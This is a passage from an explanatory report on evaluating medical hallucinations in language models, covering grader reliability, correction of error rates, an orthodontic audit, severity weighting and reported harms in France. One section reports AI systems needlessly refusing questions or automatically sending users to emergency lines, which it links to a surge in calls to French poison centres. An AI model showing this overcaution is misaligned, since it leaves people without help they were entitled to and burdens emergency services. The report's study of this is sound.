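One remedy is to tell the grader what kind of error to look for. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion, such as citing a fictional study, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. These are some of the results:

| Planted error | Caught by its own criterion |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% |
| Too much urgency | 86.4% |
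| Wrong treatment | 61.8% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% |
| Omission | 2.2% |

The grader's criterion for fabricated evidence often flags real studies. When the team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader flagged 29 of them as fabricated, in one case because "2026 is in the future". It also flagged eight of ten real studies published before 2024. The criterion flagged only 1.1% of the matching original answers, but those answers presumably cited few specific studies, so there was little to flag by mistake.

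Altogether, the grader flagged 37 of 40 real studies (92.5%), slightly more than the 90.6% of invented ones it flagged. It was evidently flagging citations in general, so the 90.6% is no evidence that it can tell a real study from a fake. A test of a grader needs real but little-known studies for the same reason that a test of a model needs real but rare compounds.

Telling GPT-4.1 which kind of error to look for helped even less with doses and thresholds, probably because it still had to recall the right number. Even when told to look for wrong doses, it missed more than two-thirds of them.

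### Checking each claim by search

The other remedy is to let the grader search the web. The team had GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, about 32 on average, search Google for each one and decide whether the results supported it. They tried this on 380 pairs that had tied under the rubrics. They excluded omissions because checking the claims in an answer can't reveal what it left out.

The checker identified the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported. It therefore caught about 78% of errors that the rubrics had missed. It did best on fabricated evidence, where it flagged every planted claim.

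But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. According to a caption in the paper, this figure comes from checking the same claim before the team altered it. If the other claims in an answer were flagged at a similar rate, a doctor would get 17 or 18 warnings about each unaltered answer. Nobody verified the original answers, so some of the warnings may have been correct. Others may have arisen because the answers contain sensible advice that a search may not confirm, such as "See your doctor if the pain gets worse."

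The results also depend on the type of error. The checker flagged 94% of the wrong doses it had picked out and 56% of the original versions, a large enough gap to be useful. For advice that conveyed too little urgency, the figures were 74% and 62%, so a warning was very weak evidence of an error.

The team considered a more careful search using MedScore, a checker designed for medical answers, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and checking them all would have exceeded the remaining budget. Its medical library also needs about 300 gigabytes of memory. Generating the answers, planting the errors and grading the results on all three benchmarks cost $1,136 in fees for hosted models. A hospital or laboratory could probably afford to measure how often its grader misses errors, even if it couldn't afford to check every claim.

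### Whether the grader has the right passage

Two other medical benchmarks test only the grader, by asking it whether a given answer is true or false. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions and correct answers from 10,000 research abstracts. A model wrote a false counterpart to each correct answer, and three other models tried to pick the true one. An item counted as hard if all three chose the false one. On hard items, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.625. If half the answers in such a test are false, a program that calls every answer false scores 0.67.

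MedHallu is also a poor test of whether a grader notices fabrication, because only 0.5% of its false answers, or about 50, contain invented methods or evidence. In 76%, the model misinterpreted the question. One question is whether high doses of vitamin C help patients with sepsis survive. The "hallucinated" answer, that vitamin C is soluble in water and plays a role in immunity, is true but irrelevant.

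A grader could even do well without knowing any medicine, because people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the false ones. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *MEDFABRIC* that software using only surface features of the text could tell them apart 80–88% of the time. Farrow and colleagues also noticed that about half the correct answers in the part they used referred to the study itself, with phrases such as "our findings", while the false ones rarely did. They dropped the items containing these references.

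The team used the remaining 490 pairs to test how much detail a rubric needs. On the hard items, GPT-4.1 had a paired AUROC of 0.641 with 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy, and 0.792 with about 29 detailed criteria written for each question. When the team removed the criteria that stated specific facts, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 4% to 39%. Criteria written for each question but kept general did worst, at 0.580. So the detailed criteria helped because of the facts they stated, which came from the same abstracts as the correct answers. Evaluators grading answers to new questions seldom have such a source.

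Kwok and colleagues built MedFabric to remove both advantages. GPT-4o first rewrote correct answers from MedHallu in its own style, then changed a small detail in each, such as a number, a name or a single "with" to "without". This produced 646 pairs that are nearly identical in wording. The team then varied the passage that the detector received. The scores are macro F1, an average of the F1 scores for true and false answers:

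| Passage given to the detector | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The correct one | Up to 91% |
| None | About 60% at best |
| A wrong one | As low as 35% |

A grader that looks excellent with the right passage may therefore be hardly better than guessing without it. The result for wrong passages is harder to interpret. Kwok and colleagues think the detector relies on the passage and is misled. But a program that gives every answer the same label scores 33%, so the detector may have labelled almost every answer a fabrication because an unrelated passage supported none of them. In that case, the main problem would be false alarms, and letting the detector report that the passage is irrelevant might help.

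Experts also did poorly. Three people with biomedical training compared the answers in 120 pairs, using a short extract from the source, and their majority verdicts were correct for 53.3% of them. Many of the extracts probably lacked the sentence needed to judge the answers. The team then checked the disputed pairs against the full documents and confirmed 85.8% of the sampled fabrications as real errors. The rest were unsupported additions, so the correct answer is debatable for about one item in seven.

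Altered numbers were among the easier changes to catch when the detector had evidence to check against. One such detector caught 76.5% of altered numbers but only 58.8% of changes that reversed a statement's meaning, such as "with" to "without". Farrow's graders, which had no reference text, had trouble with doses and thresholds. A hospital that wants to catch wrong doses should therefore give its grader a page from a drug reference and check that it is the right page.

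Kwok and colleagues tried a simple safeguard for this, a program that abstained when the question and the passage shared few words. In a test where half the passages were wrong, this raised the score on the remaining cases from 61% to 74%. Almost all of those cases had the correct passage, so the program must have abstained on about half or more. The wrong passages were easy to spot because they shared hardly any words with the questions. A passage about the right drug but the wrong age group would be much more likely to pass this check.

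### Correcting a reported rate

An evaluator who knows how often a grader misses fabrications, and how often it raises false alarms, can correct the rate it reports. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect answers like the ones to be graded, and have experts confirm that they contain no fabrications.
2. Plant one fabrication in each of some of them, and have an expert confirm that it is false.
3. Mix the altered and unaltered answers, and give them to the grader without identifying them.
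4. Calculate the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of altered answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, which is the share of unaltered answers it flags.
5. Run the grader on the model's real answers and record the share it flags, *q*.

If *p* is the true share of answers with a fabrication, the grader will flag *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of them. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

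Suppose a laboratory tests its grader on 400 chemistry procedures. It catches 150 of the 200 with a planted fabrication (75%) and flags 10 of the 200 without one (5%). It then flags 120 of a model's 1,000 real procedures, or 12%. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) = 10%, which implies these numbers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a fabrication | 75 | 25 | 100 |
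| Contains none | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The reported 12% was close to the true rate only because the misses and false alarms partly cancelled out. If a second model had 6% of its procedures flagged, its corrected rate would be 1.4%. The first model's rate would then be seven times the second's, rather than twice as high as the uncorrected figures suggest.

The correction adds uncertainty. In this example, the 95% range for the first model is roughly 5% to 15%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Checking 1,000 unaltered procedures instead of 200 would narrow the range to about 6.5% to 13.5%. If a grader flags fewer real answers than its false-alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. The evaluator should then report that the test couldn't distinguish the rate from zero.

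The planted errors must also resemble the model's own. Suppose a grader flags 6% of answers and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If all the real errors are invented studies and the grader catches 90.6% of those, the corrected error rate is 5.6%. If all the real errors are wrong doses and it catches 30.8%, the corrected rate is 16.8%. To find out which errors the model makes, experts should read a random sample of its answers, including some that the grader passed. The evaluator can then plant errors in similar proportions, or correct the rate for each type separately.

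The evaluator should repeat the test for each model. When Farrow and colleagues planted errors in answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model, the original answer won 46.7% of the pairs, compared with 30.8% for o3. This is partly because o3's answers were more than twice as long, and graders were less likely to notice an error in a long answer. Applying the catch rate from the weaker model's answers to o3 would make o3's corrected rate too low.

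## Turning error counts into a statement about risk

An error rate gives an invented citation and an invented dose equal weight, even after an evaluator corrects the rate for the grader's mistakes. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often the model's errors could hurt someone. That depends on what kinds of errors the model makes, how often people catch them, and what happens when they don't.

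### The orthodontic audit

In a study published in September 2026, Allaf and Ozcan, two orthodontists in Istanbul, sorted models' errors into severity tiers by their likely consequences. They asked five models 100 questions, once each, and the models answered from memory. Three outside orthodontists had rated the questions for relevance and clarity, but they didn't check the models' answers or the severity tiers.

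Of the 100 questions, 45 contained something that doesn't exist. In 20 of these, the made-up item was the subject of the question. In the other 25, it was a detail in a realistic clinical question, such as a fictitious bracket system listed among real ones.

Allaf and Ozcan assigned each type of error to one of three tiers, according to what a clinician who relied on it might do:

| Tier | Possible result | Examples | Answers affected (of 500) |
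|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | The patient gets different treatment | An invented protocol, an outdated claim, a wrong number | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational | The clinic wastes time or money | An invented appliance | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic | Nobody can trace the evidence | A citation that no database contains, a finding credited to the wrong person | 420 (84.0%) |

Some answers fall into more than one tier. Altogether, 449 answers (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, about seven times as many as contained a clinical error.

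Both figures depend heavily on the counting rules. Of the 449 answers, 78 were counted only because the software's request to a citation database failed, so nobody knew whether the citation existed. Without them, the overall rate is 74.2%. The software also flagged 53 answers for unsupported numbers, but Allaf and Ozcan checked these and found a wrong number in only nine.

The clinical rate also depends on what the testers chose to invent. The software could record an invented protocol only if the question contained an invention of the right type, so it would have missed one that a model made up in answer to an ordinary question. This partly explains why 60 of the 65 answers with clinical errors were responses to the 45 questions with inventions. Among answers to questions with inventions, 70% had a clinical error when the questions were about measurements and mechanics, where most of the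 inventions were protocols, concepts or equations. None did when the questions were about cases and studies, where the inventions were citations, people or trials. If the testers had invented more protocols and fewer people, the same models would probably have had a higher clinical rate.

### Whether severity changed the ranking

The table shows the percentage of each model's 100 answers that contained each kind of error. The second column leaves out the failed citation checks.

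| Model | Any hallucination | Without failed checks | Clinical | Operational | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 50 | 10 | 17 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 64 | 11 | 15 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 79 | 15 | 23 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 78 | 13 | 20 | 94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 16 | 23 | 100 |

Overall rates and clinical rates rank the models in the same order, except that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places. Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but the swap disappears when the failed checks are excluded.

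They also stress that the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 27 percentage points to 6. The gap was likely to shrink somewhat because clinical errors were much rarer for every model. In relative terms, it is about as large as before. Llama's clinical error rate was 1.6 times Claude's, compared with 1.4 times for all hallucinations, or 2.0 times without the failed checks.

The clinical differences may also be due to chance. Claude and Llama had different results on six questions, and Llama made the clinical error on all six. If both models were equally likely to fail, a split that one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. But five models make ten pairs, so one such result isn't surprising, and no pair differed significantly once Allaf and Ozcan adjusted for the number of comparisons. The study also doesn't show that the models are equally safe, since it had only a 56% chance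 of detecting a six-point difference.

The models differed much more clearly in how they cited sources. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the databases had no record of 48.9% of them. Claude gave 3.0 per answer, and the databases had no record of 15.8%. Llama therefore averaged about five untraceable citations per answer and Claude about one for every two answers, so the overall ranking mostly reflects how the models cite.

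Allaf and Ozcan devised the tiers after their main analysis but before calculating any results by tier. No outside clinician rated the severity of individual answers. To test how much their choices mattered, they recalculated the clinical rate under six definitions. The rate was 11.4% when they counted only invented protocols, 24.8% when they added invented appliances to their usual definition, and 43.6% under the broadest definition. They accept that the boundary is debatable, because an orthodontist who chose a nonexistent appliance over a suitable one would be making a clinical error.

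### Choosing the weights

A weighted score combines the tiers into one number:

score = sum over all tiers of (error rate × weight)

Suppose that, per 1,000 answers, Model A invents eight citations, while Model B invents one citation and two doses. An evaluator gives each citation a weight of 1 and each dose a weight of 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 8 | 1 |
| Invented doses | 0 | 2 |
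| Total errors | 8 | 3 |
| Weighted score | 8 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 100 = 201 |

Model B makes fewer errors but has a far worse score.

Nobody can prove that an invented dose is exactly 100 times as bad as an invented citation. But a plain error count also uses weights, and setting them all to 1 is harder to defend. The evaluator can work out which weights would change the ranking. If an invented dose has a weight of *w*, Model B scores 1 + 2*w*, which is more than Model A's 8 when *w* is above 3.5. Anyone who considers an invented dose at least four times as bad as an invented citation should therefore prefer Model A, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose between 10, 100 and 1,000.

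The same check works on the orthodontic results. If a clinical error counts at least twice as much as an operational one, and an operational error at least as much as an epistemic one, Claude always comes first, followed by Gemini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama. Gemini described invented appliances slightly less often than Claude, so it can overtake Claude, but only if an operational error counts more than half as much as a clinical one.

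Evaluators should still publish the rate for each tier. A score of 200 could mean two invented doses or 200 invented citations, and a hospital would respond to these very differently.

### How many clean answers are enough

If the counts for Models A and B come from tests of 1,000 answers each, the comparison is less certain than it looks. Model A invented no doses in its test but might invent some in the next 1,000 answers. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no invented dose is:

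(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the answer is close to:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors:

| Answers without an error | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
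| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Model A invented no doses in the test, a result that is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to three per 1,000 answers. At that rate, its weighted score would be 308, worse than Model B's 201. The test still favours Model A, but it would take more answers to be confident.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. An evaluator who finds one invented dose and still wants to exclude a rate above 0.1% would need about 4,700 answers instead of 3,000.

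The acceptable rate of fabrication depends on how many people use the model. *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle* (Chauvin, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health. If each person got one answer, and one answer in 1,000 contained an invented dose, ChatGPT would give out more than 300,000 invented doses a week. At the same rate, a ceramics laboratory that asked a model for 20 firing temperatures a week would get about one invented temperature a year.

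### Why asking again adds little

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose an evaluator asks 30 questions ten times each and finds no errors in the 300 answers. A model that knows the right dose of paracetamol will probably give it all ten times, and those ten answers reveal nothing about its knowledge of other drugs. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers the test is worth:

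effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of times the evaluator asks each question, and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same question, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If *r* is 0.8, the 300 answers give only as much information as about 37 independent ones, and the clean test excludes only rates above about 8%, not 1%.

Testing several models on the same questions has a similar weakness. In the orthodontic audit, the correlation between answers to the same question was 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind but 0.83 for clinical errors. The second figure is high partly because the coding rules allowed most clinical errors to be recorded only on certain questions. The 500 answers provide much less evidence about how often models make clinical errors in orthodontics than answers to 500 different questions would.

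Rewording the questions doesn't make the answers independent either, although it can reveal errors that a single version misses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompts on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, for example by shuffling the answer options. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark from 2023, the accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B, an old open model, stayed close to 29% whichever prompt they used. Yet its answers to 52% of the questions changed with the prompt, an effect the team calls prompt multiplicity. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed that the model was getting different questions right each time.

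The 52% shouldn't be applied to current models. A model that gets only 29% of the questions right is often guessing, and guesses change easily. The figure also counts a question if even one version of the prompt produced a different answer, so it tends to rise as testers add versions. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a question get the same answer. They treat a question as stable if that chance is at least 80%. A question with ten versions just meets that threshold if nine of them get the same answer.

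Stable answers can be more dangerous than unstable ones. Ganesh and colleagues asked two versions of Llama 3 8B about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, a question like the one in Kim and colleagues' example, and shuffled the answer options. The basic version changed its answer, while the version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline, the unsafe option, every time. A doctor who asked twice might notice the first model's uncertainty, but the second would seem reliable. The team also found that existing methods for detecting hallucinations mostly detect inconsistency, so they would tend to miss a persistent error like this one.

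An evaluator should count questions rather than answers, and count a question as clean only if the model gets every version of it right. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 different questions, all clean. Asking 300 questions ten times each is not enough. The questions must also resemble the ones people will ask, because clean results on 3,000 exam questions are little evidence of how the model will respond to a nurse's hurried note.

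### From a wrong answer to an injury

The error rate covers only the first step towards an injury:

chance of injury = error rate × share of errors that someone misses and acts on × share of those actions that cause harm

Suppose a model answers 100,000 questions about medicines, and 0.2% of the answers contain an invented dose. In one setting, a pharmacist checks every answer. In the other, patients act on the answers alone. All the percentages here are hypothetical:

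| | Pharmacist checks | Patients act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented doses | 200 | 200 |
| Missed and acted on | 20 (10%) | 160 (80%) |
| Harmful (20% of those) | 4 | 32 |

The model and its error rate are the same, but the second setting has eight times as many injuries.

This calculation should be done separately for each type of error, because the most harmful errors aren't always the hardest to notice. A pharmacist would probably notice a dose 1,000 times too high but could more easily miss one that is double the correct dose. Multiplying averages taken across all types of error could therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

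Trials with people provide some evidence about the middle step. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Testing only the models would have greatly overestimated how much they helped. But the trial didn't isolate fabrication, and part of the problem was that people left important information out of their prompts.

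Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring missed errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In their trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the team planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training didn't fully protect them. But the trial was small, and a reasoning score doesn't show what share of the errors each doctor missed.

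In the orthodontic audit, clinical errors appeared in 59 of 175 unhedged answers to the questions with inventions, but in only one of 50 hedged answers. Most of that difference arose because the coding rules excluded hedged answers from the main category of clinical error. The rule didn't apply to seven of the wrong numbers, and these appeared at almost the same rate in both groups, with one among 57 hedged answers and six among 443 unhedged ones. Seven errors are too few to settle whether hedging is related to accuracy, but they give no reason to trust an answer because of its tone.

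### Reports of harm from medicines

Some evidence comes from people who have already been harmed. *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026) discusses adverse drug reactions linked to generative AI. The researchers work at drug-safety monitoring centres in five French cities.

Three months later, France's medicines agency, ANSM, issued *Médicaments et traitements*, a public warning about AI advice on medicines. The agency knew of eight medication incidents between 2024 and 2026 in which someone had used AI, and one led to a hospital stay, according to What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026).

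The cases included paracetamol overdoses and a pregnant woman who took too much of a migraine medicine on a chatbot's recommendation. In another, someone received the wrong product after software mistranslated a prescription. Chauvin describes all eight cases as serious, which seems inconsistent with only one hospital stay. He also writes that nearly half involved people aged 18 or under, but that is three or four people, too few to show that teenagers are at special risk.

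These reports don't show how many of the harmful answers were fabrications. The chatbot may have invented the dose of the migraine medicine, or it may have given a normal dose without asking whether the woman was pregnant. As in the bromide case, a doctor would need to read the conversation to know which happened.

Eight reports also cannot give a rate of harm. A doctor who treats an overdose may never learn that the patient consulted a chatbot, and Chauvin reports that drug-safety centres fear many cases go unreported. But some of the patients in the reports might have taken the wrong dose without AI. Nobody knows how many people in France changed a dose on a chatbot's advice and came to no harm.

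### The cost of excessive caution

A developer can reduce invented doses by making a model refuse more questions or send more people to a doctor. This would improve the model's score on a test that counts only fabrications, even though omissions outnumbered fabrications among the most serious errors in both NOHARM and the clinical notes.

Too much caution can also overload the services that help people. Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, reports a surge in calls to France's eight poison centres since late July 2026, when search engines introduced AI features on a large scale. The figures come from an investigation by France Télévisions and the news agency AFP:

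| Centre | Change in calls |
|---|---|
| Lyon | Up 33% |
| Bordeaux | Up 42–51% |
| Marseille | Up 78%, with daily peaks above 140% |
| Paris | More than doubled |
| Toulouse | 250–300 a day, compared with about 100 normally |

Many of the calls were about harmless things, such as a slug in a salad or a pasteurised yoghurt eaten a day after its date. Korvaul blames developers who, to avoid legal liability, have their models refer people to emergency lines automatically.

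The timing supports a link with AI, and so do the figures from Paris, where at least half of the callers said they had consulted an AI tool first. If calls doubled, half of the current calls are additional, so callers sent by AI could account for the whole increase. But some of those who mentioned AI might have called anyway, and the reports don't include the AI answers that callers had read.

Toulouse alone now takes 150 to 200 more calls a day than usual, while the medicines agency learned of eight incidents nationwide over about three years. A call about a yoghurt may take a few minutes, whereas a paracetamol overdose can destroy someone's liver, so the larger number of calls doesn't mean that caution does more harm than bad advice. The extra calls would do the most harm if they delayed help for someone who had been poisoned.

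Evaluators can account for these harms by weighting omissions and needless refusals as well as fabrications. Suppose Model C invents two doses per 1,000 questions and needlessly refuses 20, while Model D invents none and needlessly refuses 320. Model D avoids two invented doses but adds 300 needless refusals, so it is the better choice only if 150 needless refusals do less harm than one invented dose. That may be true if people can easily ask a pharmacist instead, but it may not be if they guess the dose themselves.

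### Whether benchmark scores predict injuries

No published study seems to have linked a model's benchmark scores to later injuries among the people who used it. Allaf and Ozcan state that no clinician acted on any answer in their audit and that no patient was exposed to one. The trials with doctors and members of the public used written cases, so they couldn't have injured anyone either.

A study that did this would have to record which model each person used, what it answered, what the person did and what happened afterwards. It could compare reports of harm before and after a company replaces a model with one that scores better. But the French data include only eight reported incidents in about three years, which is too few to reveal even a large improvement.

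Poison centres may be a better place to start, because they receive hundreds of calls a day and many callers already mention AI. Staff could ask for the name of the tool and a copy of its answer, then record whether the caller had been poisoned. Researchers could put the same questions to newer models and check whether the models with better scores gave fewer dangerous answers and caused fewer false alarms.
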